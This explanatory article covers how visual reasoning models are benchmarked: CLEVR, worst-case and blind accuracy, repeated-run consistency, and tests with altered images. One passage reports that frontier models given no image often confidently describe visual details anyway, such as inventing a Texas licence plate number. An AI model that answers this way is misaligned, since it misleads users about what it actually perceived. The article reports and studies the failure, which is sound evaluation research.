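# Benchmark accuracy and the robustness of visual reasoning models

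## What benchmark accuracy measures and what robustness adds

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a natural-language question about an image. For example, given a photograph and the question "How many slices of pizza are there?", a system returns a short answer. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, proposed the open-ended form of the task and published about 760,000 questions on roughly 250,000 images. Many systems of the next few years did only this task, often by choosing from a list of common answers. The systems in general use today are vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and produce text, and answering questions about images is one of their many uses.

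Developers compare visual reasoning models on a held-out test set of images and questions with known answers. The test set is kept out of training because a model could otherwise score well by memorising the answers. A model's benchmark accuracy is the share of these questions it answers correctly. People can disagree about what a photograph shows, so Agrawal and colleagues collected ten human answers to each question and gave full credit to any answer that at least three of the ten people had given. They also reserved some of the test images and never published results on them. A large difference between a model's scores on the public and reserved images would suggest that its developers had fitted it to the peculiarities of the public ones.

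Scores on tests of this kind are now very high. MMMU Pro is a multiple-choice test of graduate-level questions with images, in 30 subjects. The leading VLM had scored 90.64% as of 1 September 2026, according to the leaderboard in Vals AI's *MMMU Pro* (2026). The original MMMU research put human experts between 76.2% and 88.6%. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models because scores have saturated. A score like 90.64% does not measure how well the model would do on slightly different versions of the same questions.

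### The CLEVR dataset

Photographs are hard to use for studying that problem because nobody has a complete record of what is in them. *CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2017) avoids this by generating its scenes. Its generator places three to ten randomly chosen objects on a plain surface. Each object is a cube, sphere or cylinder, large or small, made of shiny metal or matte rubber, in one of eight colours. The generator stores the scene as a scene graph, which lists the objects with their attributes, positions and spatial relations. The rendering software Blender then turns the graph into an image, with small random shifts of the lights and camera.

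The questions come from the same scene graph. For example, the question "What color is the cube to the right of the yellow sphere?" has a small program attached. The program picks out the yellow objects, keeps the spheres, checks that exactly one is left, finds everything to its right, keeps the cubes, checks again for exactly one, and returns its colour. Running the program on the scene graph gives the correct answer, so no human has to label anything.

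The dataset has 100,000 images and just under a million questions. Of the images, 70,000 are for training, 15,000 for validation and 15,000 for testing. Johnson and colleagues discarded questions until the answers within each family of similar questions were roughly evenly spread, which limits what a system can gain by guessing the most common answer without looking at the image. The dataset's name refers to Clever Hans, a horse of the early 1900s that appeared to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people watching. The designers worried that a statistical learner might exploit regularities in the dataset in a similar way.

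The best of the six systems tested on the CLEVR benchmark in 2017 reached 68.5% accuracy, while people reached 92.6%. The human figure is based on the majority vote of three online workers on each of 5,500 questions. Models closed the gap within a few years. In *Measuring CLEVRness*, Mouselinos, Michalewski and Malinowski (2022) list a model with 99.7% accuracy. They then trained a second program to rearrange the scenes until such models answered incorrectly.

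Researchers still use CLEVR to evaluate current VLMs, largely because it records exactly what each scene contains. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-UQBench*, built part of their benchmark from 462 CLEVR questions whose answers they verified against the scene graphs. *CVT-Bench* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning across viewpoints, uses CLEVR's rendering pipeline for 100 new scenes and 5,703 questions.

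### Accuracy as an average

A test set stands in for something larger. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats its questions as random draws from an unseen population of questions, and the accuracy on them as an estimate of the model's average score over that population. Write c(i) = 1 if the model answers item i correctly and c(i) = 0 if it does not. Then, for N items,

benchmark accuracy = (1/N) × Σᵢ c(i).

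If the observed accuracy is a and the N questions are independent, the standard error of the estimate is √(a(1 − a)/N). For a model with 95% accuracy on CLEVR's 149,988 test questions, the standard error is about 0.06 percentage points. The formula slightly underestimates the error here, because CLEVR has about ten questions on each picture and a model may get several of them wrong for the same reason. Miller found that accounting for such groups could triple the standard error on one language benchmark. If CLEVR's standard error tripled, it would still be below 0.2 percentage points.

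The average is therefore precise, but it covers only one particular population. Johnson and colleagues retrained their systems on scenes in which cubes came in four of the eight colours and cylinders in the other four, then tested them on scenes with the two palettes swapped. The best system's accuracy on questions about the colour of a cube or cylinder fell from 85% to 51%. Researchers call an input in-distribution if the process behind the training or test data could have produced it. The swapped scenes were therefore out of distribution for these systems, although a person would hardly notice the difference.

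A model can also answer in-distribution questions correctly without doing all the reasoning they call for. One CLEVR question asks for the shape of a large object to the left of a particular blue cylinder, identified through a long chain of other objects. In the accompanying image, every large object to the left of any cylinder is itself a cylinder. A model can therefore skip the chain, look left of the wrong cylinder and still answer correctly. Johnson and colleagues cut each question's program down to the shortest one that gave the same answer on the same scene. Errors rose with the length of this shortened program, but not visibly with the length of the original. The shortcut's answer counts as correct in benchmark accuracy, but asking the same question about a second scene, with a large cube to the left of some other cylinder, could expose the shortcut.

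### Worst-case accuracy

Robustness is the extent to which a model stays correct when its input changes in ways that should not matter. The simplest case is an answer-preserving change, which alters the image or question but not the correct answer. For example, a test designer might slightly move a grey cylinder at the back of a CLEVR scene when the question is about a yellow sphere at the front. Test designers also write variant families, which are groups of closely related versions of one item, each with its own known answer. The numbers in a physics diagram may change between versions, and so may the answer, while the method of solution stays the same.

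Zou, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *DynaMath*, a benchmark of mathematics questions with figures, scored VLMs on ten versions of each item. With c(i, j) recording whether the model is right on version j of item i, they defined

worst-case accuracy = (1/N) × Σᵢ minⱼ c(i, j).

Worst-case accuracy is the share of items for which the model answers every version correctly. Each version is scored 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the item receives the lowest of these scores. Average accuracy is the share of correct answers across all versions of all items.

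Under this definition, a model's robustness has no value until someone specifies which versions j ranges over. Shu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Model Weakness with Adversarial Examiner*, include the set of allowed changes in the formula and require that a human would still give every altered image the same label.

*VLTest* (2026) gives an example of how the choice of versions can determine whether a model counts as robust. A VLM correctly described some donuts as brown. It gave the same answer when the testers changed only the shading of the donuts, and when they changed only the wording, from "What color are the donuts?" to "Which color do these donuts have?" It failed when they made both changes at once. On this item, the model is robust to each change alone, but not to a set of versions that includes the combination. The size of the set also matters. Each extra version gives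 the model another chance to fail, so testing ten versions from a very large set gives only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy over the whole set.

Average accuracy does not determine worst-case accuracy. Suppose a benchmark has 100 items with 10 versions each, and a model answers 950 of the 1,000 versions correctly, or 95%. Its worst-case accuracy depends on how the 50 wrong answers are spread across the items.

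| Where the 50 wrong answers fall | Average accuracy | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| On all ten versions of the same 5 items | 95% | 95% |
| Independently of one another | 95% | about 60% |
| On one version each of 50 different items | 95% | 50% |

The middle row is 0.95 to the tenth power, or 0.599. Independent errors would produce that figure even if all ten versions were identical, as long as the model's answers were partly random, as VLMs' answers often are. Zou and colleagues therefore also gave a model the same version repeatedly and measured how often its answers agreed, since an error that recurs every time is hard to attribute to chance.

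Real models seem to fall between the rows. *Sci-Rho* (Azmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2026) tested VLMs on ten versions of each science problem. On the 52 English computer-science problems, GPT-5.4 had an average accuracy of 95.4% and a worst-case accuracy of 84.6%. If its errors had been independent, its worst-case accuracy would have been about 62%. The reported percentages correspond to 24 wrong answers out of 520, all on the same 8 problems. The exact figures deserve little weight with so few problems, but the errors clearly cluster.

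Sometimes errors are extremely clustered. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested four commercial VLMs on reading the direction of symbols on eye-test charts. On a chart where every symbol pointed up, GPT was almost perfect, while Claude and Gemini in their fast modes were almost never right. In its fast mode, Gemini gave consistent answers 96% of the time but was correct on only 43% of symbols overall.

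Models with similar benchmark accuracy can also differ in robustness. In *The Illusion of Grounding* (2026), four VLMs scored between 92.5% and 94.2% on clean inputs. Under stress from blurred images and misleading documents placed next to the question, their accuracy ranged from 41.3% to 59.9%, a spread that nobody could have predicted from the clean scores.

### Why a random sample misses rare failures

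One might hope to find a model's weak spots simply by testing more. Suppose the model fails on a fraction p of the inputs in some space, and a tester draws n of them at random. Each draw misses the failures with probability 1 − p, and all n draws miss them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a model has a 0.1% chance of failing on each independent trial, a tester who runs 1,000 trials has a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure. More than a third of such testers would therefore find nothing wrong. Raising the chance of seeing a failure to 95% takes about 3,000 trials, or about 3/p for a small failure rate p.

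The more serious a failure is, the more testing it takes to show that it is rare enough. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) give the example of a carmaker for whom one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. The carmaker would need at least 100 million miles of test driving to be reasonably confident that the car is safe enough. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the same problem for language models, which can look safe in a small trial and then give a dangerous answer when they handle billions of requests. They extrapolate from the riskiest queries in a small sample to volumes up to a thousand times larger. They study harmful output, but the same arithmetic applies to wrong answers about images. Rare-event statistics has since become a small field within language-model testing,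 and *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) cites half a dozen or more recent papers on it.

A rare failure can also go unnoticed when it does appear on a benchmark. A fault that affects 0.1% of questions would appear once or twice among the roughly 1,700 questions of MMMU Pro and lower the score by a tenth of a point, which is less than the statistical uncertainty of about one point that Vals AI reports for its scores.

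### Corruptions, fixed variants and targeted search

Testers who want more than the average on clean items have several ways of choosing altered ones, and the resulting numbers mean different things.

Random corruption means adding noise, blur, fog or heavy compression to images without tailoring the change to a particular item or model. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) set the pattern in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, each at five strengths, to a standard set of object recognition photographs. They define corruption robustness as expected accuracy when both the image and the corruption come from distributions meant to resemble real conditions, so it is still an average, but over a wider population. They use the term adversarial robustness for the worst case, where someone tailors a small change to the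 model being tested.

*VLM-RobustBench* (2026) tests current VLMs under 133 corruption settings. Because a mean can hide the bad cases, it also reports the "worst-case drop", the largest drop in accuracy under any one setting. This measure is less strict than worst-case accuracy as defined above, because it averages over items before taking the worst setting. If ten corruptions each make a model fail on a different 5% of the items, and it answers all other items correctly, its accuracy under the worst single corruption is 95%, but it answers only half of the items correctly under every one of the ten.

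With a fixed set of altered items, such as the ten versions in Azmi and colleagues' benchmark, every model answers the same questions, so comparisons are fair and the test is easy to repeat. But the designers choose the versions in advance, so the test may miss weaknesses they did not think of.

Targeted search chooses each new input using the model's answers to earlier inputs or the model's gradients, which indicate how small changes to the input would alter the output. The adversary is the person, algorithm or other model that chooses the inputs, and the search budget is the number of inputs it may try. The search also needs an oracle, a procedure that decides whether the tested model's answer is wrong. CLEVR is unusually convenient for this because the question's program can run again on the new scene graph after any rearrangement of the objects.

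Shu and colleagues compare a fixed test to a standardised exam and targeted search to an interview, in which the examiner can probe a candidate's apparent weaknesses. Their search adjusted nine features of a rendered picture, such as the lighting and the viewpoint. At 100 settings per feature, there are 10¹⁸ possible pictures of a single object, far too many to sample densely. They started from objects that the classifiers recognised well. After 500 rounds of search, the average probability given to the right label had fallen from 64% to 2% for AlexNet, an older image classifier, and from 69% to 13% for the stronger ResNet34. These systems only recognised objects, but the procedure needs only a model's outputs, so it would work on a VQA system too.

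To measure how much a targeted search gains, it has to be compared with random search, which draws from the same space without using the model's answers. Uesato and colleagues made that comparison for a simulated humanoid that had learned to stay on its feet. Random starting positions took about 110,000 trials to produce one fall, the median over five trained agents, while the targeted search took 33. The targeted search used a predictor trained on earlier stages of the same agents, which fell far more often and so provided failures to learn from. The method assumes that the finished agent fails in roughly the same ways as those earlier stages, and the search can find nothing when that is false. A fall found this way proves that a failure exists among the allowed starting positions. It doesn't show how common such failures are, because the search makes many tries and only the successful ones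 are reported.

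## Correct answers given without looking at the image

CLEVR balances the answers to its questions because a model could otherwise get some right without using the image. Testers measure this by asking the same questions without the images. The share that a model still answers correctly is its blind accuracy.

### Where blind answers come from

Some answers are more common than others. According to *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the answer is "2" for more than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench, a benchmark of spatial questions about videos of rooms. CV-Bench, another test of visual skills, includes questions about which object is closer. Books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that involve them, while bookcases are never the closer object in the 42 questions that involve them. A model that has learned these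 frequencies can do well without judging any distances.

Researchers tried early on to stop models from scoring well without looking at the image. VQA v2 (2017) paired each question with two similar images that called for different answers, a design that NaturalBench later adapted for VLMs. VQA-CP (2018) divided existing questions between training and test so that the usual answers to each type of question differed between the two. A model that had only learned the usual answers in training would then do badly on the test.

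The wording of a question, or its list of options, can also reveal the answer. In October 2026, researchers testing VLMs on computer-generated 3D objects included a deliberately flawed multiple-choice question about how many blocks an object contained. The five options were listed from smallest to largest, and the correct one was always third. Gemma4-31B, an open-weight VLM, scored 78% with the images but 100% without them, because it then chose the third option every time.

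Models can also answer blind by using world knowledge. For example, a model can estimate the height of a refrigerator from what it has read about refrigerators. Brown and colleagues found that GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions in MMMU's validation set without the images. In one family of VLMs, blind scores on MMMU rose with the size of the language model, while those on VSI-Bench stayed flat. This makes sense if world knowledge helps on MMMU but mostly not on VSI-Bench.

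Finally, a model may have seen the test items in training, since most benchmarks are public, but this is hard for outsiders to confirm. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found in *Mirage* that Gemini 3 Pro, answering two biomedical tests without the images, scored higher when the prompt named the benchmark. The model had evidently learned something about those datasets, though perhaps their style rather than the items themselves.

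### How much accuracy survives without images

Asadi and colleagues tested four frontier models, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on six benchmarks. Three covered radiology, microscopy and general medicine, and three covered academic subjects and video. Each model answered the questions with the images and again without them. Both runs used the same prompts, which referred to an image, and the models were not told when it was missing. Without the images, the models kept on average 70–80% of the accuracy they had with them. The figure for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99% and was highest on the medical ones.

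The models often did not indicate that the image was missing. On a separate set of 200 questions without images, they confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. When asked for the number on a licence plate, Gemini 3 Pro answered "BYR 3342" and added that the plate was from Texas.

GPT-5.1 did worse when it was told that the image was missing and asked for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model uses different cues when it behaves as if an image were present. However, they also asked the model to write down its reasons when guessing, so the two conditions differed in more than one way. In any case, a blind test may underestimate what a model can score without the image if the model is told that the image is missing.

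The 70–80% figure is an average of what Asadi and colleagues call the mirage score:

mirage score = blind accuracy / accuracy with images.

This ratio does not correct for chance. Suppose a model answers 75% of yes/no questions correctly with the images and flips a coin without them. Its mirage score is 50/75, or 67%, although it knows nothing about the answers without the images. If g is the accuracy of random guessing, a corrected version is

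(blind accuracy − g) / (accuracy with images − g),

which is zero for the coin-flipper. Asadi and colleagues report how many questions three of the models answered correctly without images on three of the benchmarks, which is enough to calculate the corrected score. The table does so for MMMU-Pro, where they used four options per question and g is therefore 25%.

| Model | With images | Without images | Mirage score | Corrected for chance |
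|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 73% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% | 35% |

On the microscopy and general medical tests, which have five options, the correction lowers the scores from 47–75% to 25–64%. A good deal of accuracy remains, and MMMU-Pro's designers had already removed questions that text-only models could answer. But the uncorrected ratio makes the problem look considerably larger than it is. Asadi and colleagues also state that, for every model and benchmark, blind accuracy exceeded the gain from adding images. By their own counts, this is not true of Gemini 3 Pro on the general medical test, where it scored 37.9% without images and gained 39.9 points with them.

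Chance also affects the proposed remedy, which is to delete every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. With three models, this removed about three quarters of each benchmark. If three models guessed independently at random, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.75³, or about 58%, of four-option questions. Many of the deleted questions may therefore have been valid.

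Asadi and colleagues trained a much smaller, text-only language model (3 billion parameters) on ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, using 100,000 questions and answers from its public training set without the images. On held-out questions, the model outscored the frontier VLMs and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The base language model came out about nine months before the benchmark, so its original training data is unlikely to have included the test. However, it was then trained on the benchmark's own answers, an advantage the radiologists did not have. The result is strong evidence that ReXVQA's questions contain cues to their answers, but not that the model can do a radiologist's job.

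### Training on the test set

Many benchmarks have no training set, so their designers cannot run the same experiment directly. Brown and colleagues propose that designers train a blind model on the test set itself before releasing it. The procedure has five steps:

1. Remove the images and keep the questions, options and correct answers.
2. Divide the questions at random into five parts.
3. Train a text-only language model on four of the parts, then test it on the fifth.
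4. Repeat this until each part has been the fifth one, so that every question has a score from a model that never trained on it.
5. Compare the average score with that of the same language model before training.

Each question x has a bias score, s(x). For a multiple-choice question, s(x) is the probability that the blind model assigns to the correct option. For a numerical question, it measures how close the model's answer is to the correct number. A high s(x) means the question is probably answerable without the image. The comparison in the last step separates the language model's prior knowledge from what it learned from the other test questions.

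Brown and colleagues used Qwen2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and obtained these average scores:

| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

The changes are calculated from unrounded scores. VSI-Bench and CV-Bench generate their questions from templates, and the blind model learned a lot from the patterns this creates. It learned little from MMMU, so GPT-4o's success there without images probably comes from knowledge acquired in training. The MMMU result depends somewhat on the scoring method. The change is +5.4 points if a question counts as correct whenever the right option gets the highest probability.

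These scores show what a model could exploit, since a model under evaluation does not normally train on test answers. But it can learn the same patterns from similar data. Brown and colleagues trained a VLM, LLaVA-Video-7B, on 10,000 new questions made with VSI-Bench's templates. Its accuracy rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it. The model could have made nearly all of the first gain without the video, so that gain alone does not show that it became much better at spatial reasoning.

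Designers can use the bias scores to prune a benchmark. Brown and colleagues' algorithm removes a batch of the questions with the highest s(x), retrains the blind model on the rest, and repeats. The retraining matters because each removal changes which answers are common among the remaining questions. They judged the result by the gap between the trained LLaVA-Video-7B's scores with and without video, which was 12.4 points on the full VSI-Bench. The algorithm widened the gap to between 14.1 and 14.7 points by removing 54% of the questions, while removing the same number at random left it at about 12. Filters that they wrote by hand for each question type widened it further, to 16.7 points, but produced a rather different test, because they removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction and only 2% of the easy ones.

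Correct answers given without the image may matter less for comparing models than for interpreting their scores. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) gave five lightweight models the text of 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks, without the images. The models averaged 66.7% on AI2D, a test about science diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU. The researchers removed the 40.7% of questions with an average blind accuracy above 50%, or above 80% for yes/no questions. They then removed faulty questions and those that nearly every model answered correctly with the image, leaving 7,262. The average score of 27 VLMs fell by 20.3 points, but their ranking hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.98 between the old and new scores. Some agreement was inevitable because the smaller set is part of the larger one. Still, the questions answerable without the image seem to have raised most models' scores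 by similar amounts.

### Whether a model uses the image it has

A model with high blind accuracy can answer many of a benchmark's questions without the images, but it may still use the images when it has them. Similarly, someone who knows that dogs have four legs can answer a question about a dog's legs without seeing the photograph, but may still look at it if it is available.

The October 2026 tests on 3D objects show that some answers depend heavily on the image. The researchers withheld the images from three open-weight VLMs on thirteen tasks, most of which concerned objects built from 10 to 15 blocks. On the task of counting an object's different colours, accuracy fell to zero without the images, from 52.8% for Gemma4-31B and 45.2% for Qwen3.5-27B. Always answering "7" would have scored 22%, so both models were getting information from the images when they had them.

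Removing the images lowered accuracy most when Gemma4-31B judged whether an object had a column above a given height, from 83% to 23%. This 60-point drop exaggerates how much the images had helped, because without them the model always gave the less common of the two answers. Qwen3.5-27B always gave the more common answer without images, and its accuracy fell only from 89.6% to 77%. With images, Gemma4-31B scored just 6 points above that 77%. In judging whether silhouettes were symmetrical, all three models scored the same with and without images, between 56% and 58%.

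A model can also use an image without using much of its detail. A VLM converts an image into a sequence of numerical vectors called image tokens, which its language model processes together with the question. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) removed image tokens at random while open-weight VLMs answered yes/no questions from POPE, a benchmark about whether particular objects are present. Two of the models lost only about 3% of their accuracy when 75% of the tokens were removed. Removing the whole image lowered the accuracy of all seven models tested to between 50% and 57% (chance is 50%). Models therefore need the image to do well on POPE, but they can often answer correctly with only a fraction of its tokens.

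Tokens partly duplicate one another, because the vision encoder mixes information from different parts of the image before the language model receives it. Lan and colleagues therefore also altered the images. With 75% of the image blacked out, accuracy on POPE fell from 94–98% to 76–81%. They then replaced the object in question with an unrelated one, so that the correct answer was always "no", but six VLMs still answered "yes" between 27% and 63% of the time. Low blind accuracy on a benchmark therefore does not guarantee that a model checks the relevant part of the image. The rest of the scene, such as a baseball field when the question is about a glove, may suggest an answer.

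### Altered familiar images

Some tests alter pictures of familiar things so that the correct answer is no longer the one a model would expect. Unlike with an answer-preserving change, a model that keeps its old answer is wrong. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) added a leg to animals, a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and a row or column to game boards, among other changes. They asked neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" and reviewed the generated images by hand.

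Five leading VLMs of early 2025, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered every question about the unaltered images correctly. Their average accuracy was 17.05% on the altered images and 2.12% on those of animals with an extra leg. On the altered images, 75.70% of their answers were the ones Vo and colleagues had predicted they would give if they relied on expectation. Average accuracy varied by less than one percentage point over five repetitions. GPT-5 and Grok-4 behaved similarly. Some tasks were also hard for people, whose accuracy under time pressure ranged from about 45% to 96%.

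The models' vision components seem to detect the extra legs, but the complete models did not use this information properly. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal output of vision encoders, and it counted legs with 95.26% accuracy. Removing the background from the altered images raised the complete models' accuracy to 38.14%, which suggests that the background had encouraged the expected answer.

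Newer models make the same kind of error. For *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of ordinary and altered images, mostly with small numbers of parts to count. The average accuracy of 16 VLMs fell from 91.6% on the ordinary images to 49.5% on the altered ones, while the majority vote of human annotators was right on 97.5% of the altered images. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 fell from 96.9% to 47.5%. The average on the altered images is higher than in Vo and colleagues' test, but this does not show progress because the images and question formats differ. Alzahrani and colleagues switched off the models' extended reasoning by default and did not test the strongest models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

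Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, found a similar drop for GPT-5, from 78.3% on original images to 46.7% on altered ones. Their prompts reminded the model of the usual expectation before asking about the image, which makes the test harsher than one with neutral wording. Giving models a crop or an enlargement of the altered part helped the two closed models they tested, but had little effect on several open-weight models or made them worse.

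Expectation also predicts which wrong answer a model will give. In Alzahrani and colleagues' multiple-choice test, 77% of the errors on altered images were the usual count. The pattern was almost as strong when the models had to supply a number themselves, so the list of options does not explain it. Warning the models that some images were altered raised average accuracy by only 4.3 points. Whether parts were removed or added mattered much more. The models gave the usual count 64–67% of the time when parts were removed, such as one leg of a four-legged animal, and 22–36% of the time when parts were added.

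## Accuracy when each question is asked in several versions

Ordinary benchmarks include each question only once, so a correct answer may be partly due to luck or to the particular picture. Using several versions of each question reduces this problem. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) did this in *Humanity's First Exam* with questions that most people find easy. They tested 18 models on 544 prompts, some with an image. One prompt shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

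The prompts form 136 families of four. Each family has a seed prompt and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. The scores build on three measures:

- pass@1 is the share of single attempts that are correct, which is ordinary accuracy.
- pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct.
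- pass^k is the chance that all k attempts are correct.

Kelly and colleagues apply pass@4 and pass^4 to families of related prompts. Family pass@4 measures whether a model can solve a kind of task at all, and family pass^4 measures whether it does so consistently across repeated runs and related prompts.

The top five models scored between 96% and 98% on pass@1 and 100% on family pass@4, but their family pass^4 averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest score. Across all 18 models, the gap between family pass@4 and family pass^4 ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points, so some models could solve almost every kind of task but rarely did so reliably.

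Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. The 73% is a share of the errors, not an error rate, so it also depends on how many prompts require looking at an image.

Kelly and colleagues ran each candidate seed four times on five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and kept it only if a model failed in at least one of the 20 runs. They also required that people could solve the task with common sense and that a failure would look absurd. The prompts are therefore not a random sample of easy questions, and the scores do not measure how often models fail on such questions in general. However, a seed could pass the model-failure test without being very hard for the models. If all five models had a 5% chance of failing on each run, a seed would still have a 64% chance of passing (1 − 0.95²⁰).

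### Repeated runs of the same question

A VLM's answers to the same question can vary between runs. If a model has a probability p of answering a question correctly on each run, and the runs are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ.

A benchmark averages these values over many questions, and p may differ from one question to the next. Two models with the same ordinary accuracy can therefore have very different scores on the other measures:

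| How the model answers | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right on 90% of questions, always wrong on the rest | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 90% chance of being right on every question | 90% | 99.99% | 65.6% |

Real models also differ in how consistently they answer correctly. In Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), models answer 161 questions about scientific images three times each, with tools for running code and inspecting the images. One question asks for the approximate molecular weight of a protein from its position in a gel. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3.1 Pro each got around three quarters of the questions right at least once. GPT-6 Astra got 63% right all three times, compared with 45% for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Gemini 4 Carbon scored highest, with 103 questions (64%) right all three times.

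Nothing about the question changes between these runs, so the inconsistency comes from the model's own randomness.

Both randomness and real differences between the prompts seem to affect the scores on Humanity's First Exam. A model with 96% accuracy makes an average of 0.16 errors per pass through a family's four prompts. On any one pass, it must answer all four prompts correctly in at least 84% of families, or 82% if its accuracy was 95.5% before rounding. The lowest family pass^4 among the top five models was 80.5%, below both of these figures, so some failures must have occurred on some runs but not others.

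### Questions written as programs

One way to produce several versions of a question is to write a program that picks new values at random within set limits, draws the figure, and calculates the correct answer. Zou and colleagues built the 2024 benchmark DynaMath from 501 such programs, of which 470 redraw the figure and 31 change only the text. Depending on the question, a program may change the numbers, the shape of an object, the type of function on a graph, the colours, or the connections in a network. DynaMath's worst-case score counts a question only if the model gets all ten versions right.

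Of the 14 models Zou and colleagues tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average accuracy of 64.8% and a worst-case accuracy of 35.3%. GPT-4o scored 63.7% and 34.7%. If GPT-4o's errors had been independent, it would have answered all ten versions correctly for only about 1% of the questions rather than 34.7%, so its errors must have been concentrated on some questions. Twenty students averaged 77.3% on two versions of each question. Zou and colleagues give no worst-case accuracy for people, so it is hard to say how much of the models' drop is unusual.

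Four models answered the same questions five times, at the setting that makes answers least random. On average, between 92.5% and 99.0% of a model's answers matched its first one. For 21.8% of the 501 questions, GPT-4o could solve some versions but got others wrong every time. The same was true of Qwen2-VL-72B for 29.9% of the questions. Random variation is unlikely to explain many of these cases.

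One of the questions shows a V-shaped graph and asks whether the function is differentiable at x = 0, which it is unless the corner of the V is at zero. GPT-4o tended to place the corner at zero even when it was elsewhere, so it got most of the shifted versions wrong. In another case, Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually gave the period of a sine wave as 2π, the textbook value, even when the graph showed a different period. But repeating a familiar answer accounted for only 4.1% of the errors that Zou and colleagues examined for that model, while misreading the figure accounted for 33.1%.

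Newer models are more consistent on questions of this kind. Azmi and colleagues used the same method and the same two scores in Sci-Rho, which has 606 problems in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and computer science, mostly at secondary-school level. They published results by subject for 17 models. Weighting four models' scores by the number of problems in each subject gives these overall figures for the English version:

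| Model | Average accuracy | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.4% | 77.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.7% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 86.6% | 59.7% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 84.9% | 47.7% |

GPT-5.4 lost much less of its average accuracy than GPT-4o did on DynaMath, though the comparison is rough because the questions differ. The two Qwen models differ by less than two points in average accuracy but by twelve points in worst-case accuracy. The larger model's errors were spread over more problems, so it more often failed on just one or two versions of a problem.

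GPT-5.4's 463 wrong answers were all on 134 of the 606 problems, an average of about three and a half for each of the 134. Azmi and colleagues inspected 52 of these problems and attributed 63.5% of the failures to misreading the figure, such as miscounting objects or reading a value incorrectly, and only 7.7% to calculation errors. The strongest models, GPT-5.4 and the Gemini models, had nearly the same average accuracy in all seven languages tested, including Swahili and Kazakh, but smaller models did worse in some of them.

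GPT-5.4's error rate was 37% on problems whose versions differed in colour and 5.5% on problems whose versions differed in their numbers. Only 100 of the 6,060 questions, from about ten problems, involved colour changes, and those problems may have been hard in any colour, so the difference does not show that changing colours causes more errors than changing numbers.

The versions of a problem may also differ in difficulty. In one problem, a figure shows a curve and a line crossing it at two points, and the task is to find where the tangent to the curve is parallel to that line. GPT-5.4 calculated the answer correctly in a version where the answer was −0.40. In another version, the answer was 0.01, and the point looked almost at zero. GPT-5.4 began with the right method but then relied on the figure and got the answer wrong. Sci-Rho accepts answers within 1% of the correct value, so even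 an answer of 0 would have counted as wrong, although it is off by only 0.01. Worst-case accuracy is sensitive to such differences because one unusually demanding version can make a model fail the whole problem.

### Charts redrawn with new data

Programs can also turn each existing benchmark question into several versions. Some change only how the data looks. *TableVista* (2026) turns 3,000 table problems into 30,000 images, some with parts of the table masked or split, and uses human checks to ensure that the questions can still be answered.

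Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *CHARTOGRAPHER*, do the opposite. They keep the design of a chart and change its data, in five steps:

1. A VLM converts the chart into a table of data and a program that draws it.
2. The VLM compares the redrawn chart with the original and corrects the differences, up to five times. People review the difficult cases.
3. A second program generates ten new sets of data with the same structure.
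4. The drawing program makes a chart from each set.
5. A third program calculates the new answer from the data. The question normally stays the same.

Jiang and colleagues applied this to 440 questions from three benchmarks: ChartQA, which has mostly conventional charts, CharXiv, which has figures from scientific papers, and ChartMuseum, which has more varied designs, such as maps and timelines. Redrawing a chart could itself make it easier or harder to read. They therefore also tested the models on charts redrawn with the original data. These are the average accuracies of the nine proprietary models:

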